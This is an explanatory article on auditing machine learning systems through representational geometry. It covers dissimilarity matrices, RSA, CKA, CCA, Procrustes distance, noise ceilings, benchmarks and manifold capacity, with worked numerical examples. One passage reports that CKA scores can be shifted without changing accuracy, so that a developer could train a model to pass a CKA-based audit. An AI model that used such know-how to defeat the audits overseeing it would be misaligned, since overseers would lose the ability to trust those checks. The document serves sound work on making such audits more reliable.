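# Auditing machine learning systems through the geometry of their internal representations, in computing and in biology

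## What is representational geometry, and what does it mean to audit a system with it?

Representational geometry is the pattern of distances, angles and directions among a system's internal states for different inputs. The system may be an artificial neural network processing sentences, a patch of a monkey's visual cortex responding to photographs, or a population of gene-edited cells. An investigator records many numbers for each sentence, photograph or cell, treats them as the coordinates of a point, and studies the resulting cloud of points. Neuroscientists developed the approach to compare brains with computer models. Researchers in machine learning and cell biology have since adopted it for geometric audits, which check whether a model has learned a distinction, whether an update has altered it, or whether it will fail on new data.

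### From recorded numbers to distances

For these measurements, a representation need only be a matrix with one row per input and one column per feature. A feature is whatever the investigator recorded, such as the activation of one unit in a network, the firing rate of one neuron, or the activity of one gene. Many neuroscientists mean something stronger by the word. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, interpret neuronal activity as serving to represent some content, with successful behaviour as the ultimate objective. Much of the argument over geometric evidence is about whether the recorded activity serves that function in the system that produced it.

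Suppose that a very small network has two internal units, and that someone shows it four pictures and writes down the activations.

| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 4 |
| dog | 4 | 3 |
| car | 4 | −3 |
| truck | 0 | −5 |

The next step is to compute the distances between these rows. Cosine distance, a common choice, compares the directions of two rows and ignores their lengths. It is 1 minus the dot product of the two rows (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by the product of their lengths. Every row in the table has length 5 (for cat, √(3² + 4²) = 5), so the divisor is always 25. For cat and dog, the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. For cat and car, it is 3×4 + 4×(−3) = 0, so the distance is 1. For cat and truck, it is 3×0 + 4×(−5) = −20, so the distance is 1.8. A distance of 0 means that two rows point the same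 way, 1 that they are at right angles, and 2 that they point in opposite directions.

The same arithmetic for all pairs yields the representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM.

| | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| dog | 0.04 | 0 | 0.72 | 1.60 |
| car | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.40 |
| truck | 1.80 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

The matrix is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so six numbers specify it completely. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes an RDM as a record of the distinctions a representation emphasises and those it plays down. The toy network hardly distinguishes the cat from the dog. It separates animals well from vehicles, though the dog is considerably closer to the car than the cat is.

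Cosine distance is one of several options. Neuroscientists often prefer correlation distance, which is cosine distance computed after subtracting each row's average, because it is unaffected by the overall level of activity in a brain region. Others use Euclidean (straight-line) distance, or distances that account for measurement noise. The choice can change the RDM and therefore the investigator's conclusions.

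### What a rotation changes and what it leaves alone

The dot products from the worked example form the Gram matrix, XXᵀ, where X is the table of activations and Xᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. In the example, every diagonal entry is 25, and the off-diagonal entries are 24 for cat and dog, 0 for cat and car, −20 for cat and truck, 7 for dog and car, −15 for dog and truck, and 15 for car and truck. Lengths, angles and distances can all be computed from these entries. For instance, the squared Euclidean distance between cat and dog is 25 + 25 − 2×24 = 2, which matches the direct calculation, (3 − 4)² + (4 − 3)² = 2.

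We can now rotate the axes so that the new feature 1 is 0.6 times the old feature 1 plus 0.8 times the old feature 2, and the new feature 2 is 0.6 times the old feature 2 minus 0.8 times the old feature 1. The cat moves from (3, 4) to (5, 0), the dog from (4, 3) to (4.8, −1.4), the car from (4, −3) to (0, −5) and the truck from (0, −5) to (−4, −3). All eight coordinates change, but the dot product of cat and dog is still 5×4.8 + 0×(−1.4) = 24, and that of dog and truck is still 4.8×(−4) + (−1.4)×(−3) = −15. The other dot products are also unchanged, so the Gram matrix and the RDM stay the same.

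This holds for every orthogonal rotation, meaning any change of axes that preserves lengths and angles, including reflections. Such a change multiplies X by a matrix Q for which QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Multiplying by the identity matrix changes nothing, so (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

Geometry is useful for comparing networks because two networks can hold the same arrangement of inputs on differently rotated axes. Comparing the distances between inputs then shows a perfect match, even though comparing the networks unit by unit shows nothing in common. One limit is that individual features still matter when an investigator can see only some of them. In the original table, the dog and the car both have a value of 4 on feature 1, but after the rotation they have 4.8 and 0. An investigator who recorded only that feature would conclude that the network confuses dogs with cars before the rotation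 and separates them sharply after it, although the full geometry is identical.

### Comparing two systems that share no parts

An RDM has one row and one column per input, however many features went into it, so we can compare the RDMs of systems that have only their inputs in common. Suppose people rate how different the same four pictures look, on a scale from 1 to 10, and give cat and dog 1, car and truck 2, cat and car 6, dog and car 7, dog and truck 8, and cat and truck 9. We have no reason to expect a rating of 6 to correspond to any particular cosine distance, so it is fairer to compare the order of the pairs. Spearman's rank correlation does this by replacing each distance with its rank and then correlating the ranks.

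The network's order, from nearest to farthest, is cat–dog, car–truck, dog–car, cat–car, dog–truck, cat–truck. The people's order is the same except that dog–car and cat–car are swapped. Those two pairs each differ by one place, so the squared rank differences add up to 2. With n pairs and no ties, the rank correlation is 1 minus 6 times that sum, divided by n(n² − 1). For six pairs this gives 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94, on a scale from −1 (reversed orders) to 1 (identical orders).

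A correlation of 0.94 is not impressive with only four pictures. The usual significance test, which Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe, shuffles the labels of the inputs in one of the two matrices many times, recomputes the correlation each time, and counts how often it is at least as high as with the real labels. Four pictures allow only 24 labellings. Two of them reach 0.94, the true one and the one that swaps the cat and the dog, so a correlation this high would occur by chance one time in twelve. The number and choice of inputs limit what any comparison of RDMs can establish.

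*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced the method of that name, or RSA, as a way to evaluate computational models of vision using measured brain activity. Such comparisons face what the paper calls a correspondency problem. Nobody knows which unit in a model should match which voxel (a small cube of tissue) in a brain scan, or which single cell recorded by an electrode. The same problem arises between two people's brains, between species, and between two kinds of recording. RSA avoids it by comparing RDMs instead of the activity patterns themselves. The paper demonstrated RSA on functional magnetic resonance imaging of early visual cortex and the face-selective fusiform area, which it related to models of widely varying complexity.

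*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, traces the underlying idea to 1970, when the psychologists Shepard and Chipman compared the relations among mental representations with the relations among the objects they represent. Machine-learning researchers have added other ways to compare two representations without matching their units, including centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1, and Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after the best possible rotation.

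### The parts of an audit

An audit starts from a stated claim about the system and needs a measure of geometry that bears on that claim. A value such as 0.94 is not enough on its own, because the audit also needs a reference or null value that shows what the measure would be if the claim were false, and an outcome outside the geometry that the measure is supposed to track.

A company might retrain a language model on legal documents and claim that its handling of medical questions has not changed. To test this, an auditor could run 500 medical questions through the old and new models, build an RDM for each model, and compute the rank correlation between the two RDMs. A correlation of 0.9 could be high or low, depending on the reference correlation between copies of the model that differ only in harmless details of training, which might be 0.99 or 0.85. Whether a drop below the reference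 matters depends on the outcome, such as the share of medical questions on which the answers have become worse. An auditor who never looks at the answers learns only how similar the arrangement of the 500 points is in the two models.

An auditor who tries several distance measures and reports only the most convenient result shows very little about the system. *A framework for auditing grounding claims* (2025) addresses claims that a system's internal states correspond to meanings. It allows auditors to compare distances between internal states with distances between the intended meanings, but requires them to declare both metrics and their scales. It also separates questions that a single geometric score can easily conflate. For example, training a model on pairs of images and captions, as OpenAI did with CLIP, aligns the representations of images and text, but the alignment's accuracy, origin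 and causal role must each be assessed separately.

### Descriptive, predictive and causal claims

Three different claims can stand behind the statement that a system "has" a certain geometry.

A descriptive claim is a claim about the geometry of a system's representations. For example, the toy network places the cat near the dog, which anyone with the activations can confirm. Such a claim can still be wrong because of noise, too few inputs or an unsuitable distance measure, but it does not predict the network's behaviour.

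A predictive claim uses the geometry to forecast what the system will do. Because the dog lies nearer to the car (0.72) than to the truck (1.60), one might predict that the network will mistake dogs for cars more often than for trucks when the pictures are blurred. An investigator can test this by blurring the pictures and counting the mistakes. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that geometric properties can support such predictions, provided the investigator commits to a specific quantity. This condition is demanding because the same failures may be compatible with a cloud of points that has collapsed into fewer directions and with a cloud that has moved as a whole, and a quantity that is the same in both cases does not explain which change to watch for. A successful forecast also does not show why it succeeded, since the geometry and the errors may both depend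 on something else, such as the amount of training data for each category.

A causal claim is that the system uses the geometry, so that changing the geometry would change what the system does. Suppose the last step of the toy network calls a picture an animal when feature 2 is positive and a vehicle when it is negative. Setting feature 1 to zero for every input would then reduce the RDM distances within each category to 0 and raise those between categories to 2, but the network's answers would stay the same. Feature 1 made the dog lie so close to the car, but it played no part in the decision. Discovering this would require an intervention or full knowledge of the later steps.

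*A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) builds the distinction into its verdicts, which include "Causal-use", "Present-only" and "Unsupported". Its controls are cases with a known answer: a signal that the model uses, a signal that is equally easy to recover but unused, and matched filler in place of the signal. The protocol assigned the right verdict in all three runs of each. In the same search over the geometric structures of the models under study, no candidate passed, and the verdict for the whole family was "Unsupported". Altering the geometry did change what these models generated, but that was not enough to identify which geometric structure, if any, caused the change. The protocol therefore requires more than a change in output to support a causal claim, which is a stricter standard than most geometric studies use.

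### How this differs from testing outputs and from probing

The obvious alternative to a geometric audit is to test the system's outputs, and for most purposes these tests come first because outputs are what users meet. But two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, then give different answers on inputs that nobody tested. Performance is also a poor guide to internal organisation. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that image-recognition models with better scores often agree less well with human judgements of similarity. They also note that closer agreement with humans does not always bring better performance or more human-like behaviour, so geometry does not reliably predict outputs either. Like output tests, a geometric audit covers only the inputs that somebody fed in.

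Linear probing is more closely related to geometric analysis. A probe is a simple classifier that an investigator trains on a representation to find out what can be read from it. On the toy network, a probe for "animal or vehicle" would score 100%, since the sign of feature 2 separates the two classes. It would also score 100% on a network that mapped both animals to one point and both vehicles to another, even though that network could not distinguish a cat from a dog. Kriegeskorte and Kievit illustrate this with ten hypothetical arrangements of points, eight of which allow two classes to be told apart. They also cite Brouwer and Heeger's work on colour. A classifier can decode which colour a person is seeing from activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but the arrangement of colours there does not resemble perceived colour, unlike the arrangement in the later area V4.

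Fitting a probe can also alter the geometry under study. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) measured the distances among stimuli in a range of vision models before and after a linear fit to human similarity judgements. Every model's geometry moved towards that of VICE, an embedding derived from such judgements, and models that started far from it, such as EfficientNet B7 and NASNet Large, moved a great deal. A good score after fitting therefore reflects both the model and the probe. An RDM computed on the raw activations involves no fitting, but it does not single out which distinctions a later stage could easily read.

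### One set of measures for brains, cells and networks

An RDM is built the same way whatever the columns are. The proposal to base a common auditing programme on this fact dates from January 2026, when *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) introduced a score called Shesha. Shesha measures how closely the distances among inputs match when they are computed from random halves of a representation's features. The first version of the paper presented such stability measures as a complement to similarity scores for auditing both biological and computational systems. It covered seven domains: vision, language, audio, video, protein sequences, molecular profiles and recordings from neurons. It also drew on CRISPR experiments, in which researchers alter chosen genes and measure how the cells respond.

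The same calculation can mean different things in different domains. The columns are recorded neurons in one domain, genes in another and model coordinates in a third, and two features may disagree for different reasons in each. Raju later revised the paper and narrowed its claims accordingly. The revised version states that the biological experiments show that the statistic can be applied outside artificial networks, and that they are not an argument for a shared mechanism. Its direct functional evidence concerns linear probes on subsets of features, and it makes no claim about steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations.

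## How is the geometry of two systems compared, and when do the scores mislead?

Many geometric audits compare two representations of the same inputs, such as those of a model before and after an update, or those of a model and a brain region. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores for this. The best known are representational similarity analysis (RSA), centered kernel alignment (CKA), canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and Procrustes distance. These scores can differ widely for the same two systems, because each is insensitive to different changes in the representations.

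The answers can differ widely, as a small example shows. Two networks process the same four pictures, and in both, feature 1 separates animals from vehicles. Feature 2 separates small things from large ones in network A, but daytime pictures from nighttime ones in network B.

| Input | A, feature 1 | A, feature 2 (size) | B, feature 1 | B, feature 2 (lighting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
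| dog | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| car | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| truck | −3 | −1 | −3 | 1 |

Every column here averages zero. Columns in real data rarely do, so CKA, CCA and Procrustes comparisons start by subtracting each column's average, which keeps the position of the whole cloud of points from affecting the result. The two networks match completely on the first distinction and not at all on the second.

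### RSA: the order of the distances

With Spearman's rank correlation ρ, the RSA score is ρ(d_X, d_Y), where d_X and d_Y list the entries above the diagonal in the RDMs of representations X and Y. These are the squared Euclidean distances in the example:

| Pair | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 4 | 4 |
| car–truck | 4 | 4 |
| cat–car | 36 | 40 |
| dog–truck | 36 | 40 |
| cat–truck | 40 | 36 |
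| dog–car | 40 | 36 |

Tied pairs share the average of their ranks, so the ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 5.5 for network A, and 1.5, 1.5, 5.5, 5.5, 3.5 and 3.5 for network B. The correlation between these ranks is 0.5.

Rotating the axes doesn't change the score with Euclidean or cosine distance, but it can with correlation distance, because each row's average across features depends on the axes. Ranking also discards the size of the gaps. The step from 36 to 40 counts as much as the step from 4 to 36, and if network A's animals were a hundred times farther from its vehicles, the score would stay the same. Pearson's correlation, which uses the distances themselves, gives 0.98 for these two lists.

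### Linear CKA: the largest directions

Linear CKA compares the two Gram matrices, the tables of dot products between inputs. The easiest way to compute it uses the features instead:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

XᵀY contains the dot product of every feature of X with every feature of Y, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the example, the dot product of the two animal–vehicle features is 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 36, and every other pair of features from A and B gives 0. The numerator is therefore 36² = 1,296. Within each network, the dot product of feature 1 with itself is 36, that of feature 2 with itself is 4, and that of the two features with each other is 0, so each norm in the denominator is √(36² + 4²) = √1,312. The score is 1,296/1,312, or 0.99, for the same two networks that scored 0.5 on RSA.

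Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks and rewrote it in a form that explains this result:

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² × √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Each λᵢ is an eigenvalue of X's Gram matrix and measures how much the inputs vary along one principal direction of the cloud. The eigenvector uᵢ gives the relative positions of the inputs along that direction, and μⱼ and vⱼ are the same quantities for Y. The term ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is 1 if the two directions arrange the inputs identically and 0 if they are unrelated.

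Both networks in the example have eigenvalues of 36 and 4. A shared direction contributes the product of its two eigenvalues, so the animal–vehicle direction contributes 36 × 36 = 1,296, while a shared second direction would have contributed only 4 × 4 = 16. A ninefold difference in variance therefore produces an 81-fold difference in weight. High-variance directions dominate CKA for this reason, and two networks can differ completely in a low-variance direction and lose only about one hundredth of the score.

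Rotation and uniform scaling leave linear CKA unchanged, but stretching or copying individual features changes it. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that copying features changes the weights of the directions in the sum. If network A held nine copies of its size feature instead of one, it would contain no new information, but its CKA with the original would be only 0.78.

CKA also has a nonlinear version, kernel CKA, which replaces the dot products with another measure of similarity between inputs. A common choice is the RBF kernel, which decreases with distance at a rate set by a bandwidth that the investigator chooses. A small bandwidth emphasises close neighbours over the overall layout.

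### Canonical correlation: whatever a linear map can recover

CCA finds the weighted combination of X's features and the weighted combination of Y's features that correlate most strongly across inputs. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. CCA computes the correlations by replacing X with Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), which gives every direction the same variance, and doing the same for Y. The singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. A common summary is the average of their squares. The correlations in the example are 1 for the shared distinction and 0 for the other, so the summary is 0.5.

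CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation, including stretching and mixing features. The argument for this is that the next layer could undo such a transformation by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues object that the scale of a direction carries information, because networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components and because training depends on scale. They also prove that any score with this invariance gives the same result for every representation with at least as many independent features as inputs. In the four-picture example, any two networks with three independent features each would get a perfect CCA score.

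Two variants of CCA are meant to reduce the influence of noisy directions with little variance. SVCCA first discards the smallest principal components, and PWCCA weights each correlation by how much of the original representation it accounts for. The SVCCA score depends on the threshold for how much variance the remaining components must explain. In the example, feature 1 carries 90% of the variance, so a threshold of 99% keeps both features and gives a score of 0.5, while a threshold of 85% keeps only the first and gives a score of 1.

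Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on ten convolutional networks with identical architectures and different random starts. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. This held 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and between 1.4% and 15.1% with the CCA variants. The scores differed much less on transformers, the architecture behind language models, where all of them did reasonably well.

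### Procrustes distance: what remains after the best rotation

Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all orthogonal rotations Q. Its square equals ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. In the example this gives 40 + 40 − 2 × 36 = 8, so the distance is about 2.8. Dividing the nuclear norm by ‖X‖ × ‖Y‖ removes the overall scale and gives 36/40 = 0.9. The angular Procrustes distance is the angle with this cosine, about 26 degrees.

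In Procrustes distance, a shared direction contributes the square root of the product of its eigenvalues, which is 36 for feature 1 and would be 4 for feature 2. The large direction has nine times the weight of the small one, compared with 81 times in CKA. Procrustes distance is therefore more sensitive than CKA to changes in small directions, though it still gives more weight to large ones. Like CKA, it counts a stretched feature as a difference even if the next layer could easily undo the stretch. Unlike CKA, angular Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so it is better suited to grouping many models by similarity.

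### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of a brain region may score far below 1, because noise in the recordings lowers its correlation with the measured RDM. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the score a perfect model would get. Suppose an experimenter measures a region twice with independent noise, and the two RDMs correlate at 0.36. A perfect noise-free model would then be expected to correlate with either of them at √0.36, or 0.6. A model that scores 0.55 is close to this ceiling, although 0.55 looks mediocre on a scale that ends at 1.

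With several participants, the toolbox by Nili and colleagues gives the noise ceiling as a range. The upper end comes from correlating each person's RDM with the average over everyone, which is slightly too high because the average includes that person's own noise. The lower end leaves the person out of the average, which makes it slightly too low. A model that scores below the range is missing something that participants have in common. If it scores inside the range, it may be right, or the data may be too noisy to show where it is wrong.

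An artificial network usually gives the same activations each time for the same input, so measurement noise is rarely the problem. The score between copies of the network trained from different random starting points is a better reference.

### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, asked what happens to linear CKA when one group of points moves away from the rest in a straight line. As the distance grows, the CKA between the original representation and the altered copy approaches

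ρ/(1 − ρ) × (‖mean of the group‖² / mean of ‖x‖²) × √PR

where ρ is the group's share of the inputs, x is the position of an input, and PR is the participation ratio, a count of how many directions carry appreciable variance. We can apply this to network A by moving only the truck. The first factor is 1/3, the second is 1 because all four points have the same length, and the participation ratio is 40²/1,312, or 1.22. The limit is 0.37, whatever direction the truck takes. If one image out of 10,000 moves, the first factor is about 0.0001, so a single outlier can bring the score close to zero.

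The researchers also tried this on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They took the last hidden layer's representations of 10,000 images and moved those of one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries of a linear classifier. CKA between the original and altered representations fell to nearly zero, although the same classifier remained more than 90% accurate on both. Moving a single image's representation also lowered the score drastically, but only when it was moved far.

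In another experiment they retrained the network to produce chosen CKA values between its layers, while a second term in the training objective kept its outputs close to the original ones. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they maximised CKA between all layers, and to 85.4% when they minimised it. They could also make the table of layer-by-layer scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot with little loss of accuracy. The experiment shows that CKA can vary almost independently of overall performance, although similar accuracy does not prove that two networks agree on every image.

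Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to discredit CKA, and that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications. They are most concerned about models whose training the investigator does not know or control, such as downloaded ones. Auditors often examine such models, and a developer who knew that an audit relied on CKA could train a model to pass it.

### Few inputs and many features

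CKA also has a statistical bias, which can make unrelated data look similar. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of two matrices of independent random numbers with N inputs and with P₁ and P₂ features. It simplifies to

√(P₁ / (P₁ + N + 1)) × √(P₂ / (P₂ + N + 1))

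Both factors in the formula approach 1 as the number of features grows. The brain-imaging data covered 720 images, with an average of 997 voxels in the early visual area V1 and 112 in the left fusiform face area. If we replace all the measurements with random numbers and compare them with a network layer of 100,000 units, the formula gives a score of 0.76 for V1 and 0.37 for the face area. This difference comes only from the voxel counts, but an investigator could easily mistake it for a finding about the brain.

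Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data from three people and magnetoencephalography (MEG) data, which records magnetic fields outside the head, from three others. They ran each comparison on the real data, on random data, and on data with the images shuffled so that brain responses no longer matched the network's inputs. Ordinary CKA was high for random data. For fMRI, it was only slightly higher on the real data than on the shuffled data, and for MEG, the two scores did not differ.

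A corrected version, debiased CKA, removes the contribution of each input's similarity to itself and can fall below zero. It gave zero for the random and shuffled data. For fMRI data in the correct order, it gave small positive values and reproduced the familiar pattern in which early visual areas match early network layers and later areas match later layers. It showed no alignment with MEG data, which may reflect the signal quality of those recordings. The shuffled control is easy to run, and any comparison between a model and a brain should include it.

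The number of inputs affects the score even when both systems are artificial networks. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA gave stable scores between vision models with 10,000 images, but one with a very local kernel needed 30,000.

### Optimising the score directly

A high score could still be good evidence if only systems with the right content could reach it. Cloos, Li and colleagues tested this in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), using recordings from five experiments with monkeys. They started with random noise of the same shape as the recordings and adjusted it step by step to raise a chosen similarity score. As the score rose, they checked how well a classifier could decode task information from the adjusted noise, such as whether the animal was attending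 to colour or motion.

A score counted as good once decoding accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to the accuracy on the real recordings. On one prefrontal dataset, the minimum good score ranged from below 0.5 for some measures to almost 1 for others. An angular Procrustes score above 0.5 was enough on that dataset, but a second dataset required more than 0.8. There, decoding accuracy stayed below that of the real recordings even when CKA or ordinary linear regression scores were close to 1.

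CKA and Procrustes can disagree because they weight directions differently. The optimised noise first acquired the largest principal component of the recordings. It then picked up the smaller components fairly early when the target was Procrustes, but only at very high scores when the target was CKA. If the task information sits in a small component, CKA can therefore be nearly perfect without it. When Cloos and colleagues optimised the two scores together, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score on the dataset they examined, but not the reverse.

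These datasets were artificial, and a network trained on a real task may never learn such a solution. But the researchers also compared the recordings with recurrent networks trained on the monkeys' task, and the measures ranked those networks in different orders.

### What the scores do measure

Despite these failures, CKA and CCA have an exact meaning in terms of linear readouts, as Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They assign each input a random target value, uncorrelated across inputs, and find the best linear readout of those values from X and the best from Y, with a penalty that keeps the readouts from growing without limit. They measure the agreement between the two sets of predictions by their dot product, then average it over many random sets of targets. If the penalty is on the size of the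 readout weights, the normalised average is exactly linear CKA. If it is on the size of the readout's output, the result is the CCA summary, the mean squared correlation.

This also explains why large directions dominate. Reading a small direction at full strength takes large weights, so a penalty on weights weakens the readout. Networks A and B give the same strong readout of "animal or vehicle". Only network A gives a readout of size, but that readout is weak, so the difference hardly affects the average.

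The result is compatible with the experiments of Davari and colleagues, which showed that a change to a representation can greatly lower CKA without stopping a particular classifier from working. CKA reflects average agreement over all possible targets, and most of these are arbitrary labellings of no practical interest. Harvey and colleagues suggest that an investigator with a particular task in mind can use the agreement on that task instead. They also show that a small Procrustes distance limits how far the optimal readouts of two systems can differ on average. Readouts that are similar on average imply a small Procrustes distance only when the representations have a low participation ratio. These results concern what a later stage could read out linearly, and they don't establish what the system uses.

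Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, shows that RSA and CKA are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. For squared Euclidean distances, subtracting the row and column averages from the RDM leaves −2 times the centred Gram matrix, so the cosine similarity between two centred RDMs is linear CKA. The gap between 0.5 and 0.99 in the example therefore came mostly from ranking the distances.

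RSA and CKA often give similar results in practice. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain regions with vision and language models during scene perception, and the two measures' scores correlated at 0.91 across regions. But compared with RSA, CKA raised the apparent alignment of the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a higher visual region, and lowered that of early visual areas, so the choice of measure could affect which region appears to match a model best.

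### Benchmarks with a known answer

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) evaluates 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests use models that differ only in their random seed, and check whether models with more similar representations also have more similar accuracy or predictions. In the other four, the expected result is known in advance. One trains groups of models on data with a shortcut, an artificial clue to the label, that is more reliable for some groups than for others. A good measure should rate models within a group as more similar than models from different groups. Two more tests do the same with randomised labels and altered training inputs, and the last checks whether the measure rates layers as less similar the further apart they are.

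No measure did well everywhere. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which measures how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both representations, was the best choice for vision, although researchers seldom use it. The version of orthogonal Procrustes that first scales both matrices to unit length was consistently in the top half. The table gives results for BERT, a language model, on film reviews, and for ResNet18 on photographs.

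| Measure | Tracks predictions, BERT | Tracks predictions, ResNet18 | Detects shortcuts, BERT | Detects shortcuts, ResNet18 | Orders layers, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| SVCCA | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| PWCCA | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
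| Jaccard | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The columns on predictions and layers show rank correlations, and those on shortcuts show areas under a precision–recall curve, where 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly. Most measures separated the groups for ResNet18, but none came close to doing so for BERT. Correlations with predictions were moderate at best, even though the final classifier takes these representations directly as input. Differences in accuracy were even harder to detect. For BERT, the first five measures in the table had slightly or moderately negative correlations, when they should have been positive.

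Most of these tests use only the last hidden layer, and models trained under different conditions may not differ internally in the intended way. Still, if a measure misses a planted shortcut, its failure to find one in a real model is poor evidence that the model has none.

### Matching the measure to the claim

Procrustes distance is a better default than CKA for checking a claim that retraining has caused no drift, because it gives more weight to low-variance directions and a small distance bounds how much linear readouts can have changed. If an auditor gets a low CKA score, the next step is to check for outliers or a displaced class before concluding that the model works differently.

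RSA with a noise ceiling and debiased CKA with a shuffled control are both suitable for testing a claim that a model resembles a brain region. Linear CKA is still a sensible way to match layers across networks, given thousands of inputs. CCA suits the narrower claim that two systems contain the same linearly readable information regardless of scale, but only with many more inputs than features. Jaccard similarity directly measures how much two systems agree on an input's nearest neighbours, so it suits claims about neighbours, such as that a search engine built on a new model will return the same documents.

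To test a claim about a single task, such as detecting tumours in scans, the auditor should fit a readout for that task in each system and compare the two sets of predictions on new scans. An average over every possible readout is the wrong quantity for such a claim.

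## Can geometry predict how a vision model will transfer or fail?

To classify flowers or skin lesions, people usually take a published network that already recognises everyday objects, keep its internal features, and train a new linear classifier on them. The result depends heavily on which network they start from. They usually choose the one with the highest accuracy on its original task, since developers publish that figure. Researchers have tested whether the geometry of a network's representations is a better guide. The results are fairly encouraging for transfer to new classes of object, though weaker than the headline figures suggest, and poor for predicting errors on damaged images.

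### Why the size and shape of a class's cloud matter

Researchers call the cloud of points for a single class, such as all photographs of dogs, an object manifold. *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (2015) notes that linear classification depends only on the clouds' convex hulls. A cloud's convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains the whole cloud. If the outermost points all lie on one side of a flat boundary, so do all the points between them.

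*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) calculated how many such clouds a linear readout can separate. It found that an irregular cloud behaves much like a ball with a suitable radius and number of dimensions, and that small balls with few dimensions are the easiest to separate. Its central quantity is manifold capacity, the critical number of linearly separable classes per neuron (Chung and Abbott, 2021, *Neural population geometry*). With a capacity of 0.18, a layer of 500 neurons could separate about 90 classes.

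Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, use a recent version of this theory. It starts with the clouds of P classes, projects them onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions, and asks whether a linear classifier can still separate them. The critical dimension, N_crit, is the smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half the time. Capacity is α = P/N_crit, and the theory breaks it down into three properties of the clouds:

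α = Ψ × (1 + 1/R²) / D

The effective radius R measures how widely a class's points spread relative to its centre, and the effective dimension D measures how many directions they spread in. Both give more weight to the points that constrain the boundary between classes. If D is 10, R is 1 and the third quantity, Ψ, is 0.9, the capacity is 0.9 × 2/10 = 0.18. If the other two quantities stay the same, halving D raises the capacity to 0.36, and halving R instead raises it to 0.45.

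Ψ is the effective utility, which runs from 0 to 1 and is low when a network has compressed its classes more than it needed to. In the formula, 1/R² grows without limit as R shrinks towards zero, but capacity cannot, because even single-point classes are hard to separate if there are enough of them. If R falls from 0.1 to 0.05, for example, the term in brackets rises from 101 to 401. If D has not changed and the clouds were already so small that shrinking them further makes them no easier to separate, Ψ must fall to about a quarter of its previous value.

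### Counting dimensions with the participation ratio

The participation ratio is a simpler measure of dimension. It uses the eigenvalues λ of the cloud's covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

For a cloud with variances of 6, 3 and 1, the ratio is 10²/(36 + 9 + 1) = 100/46, or about 2.2. It would be 3 if the three variances were equal and 1 if all the variance lay in one direction.

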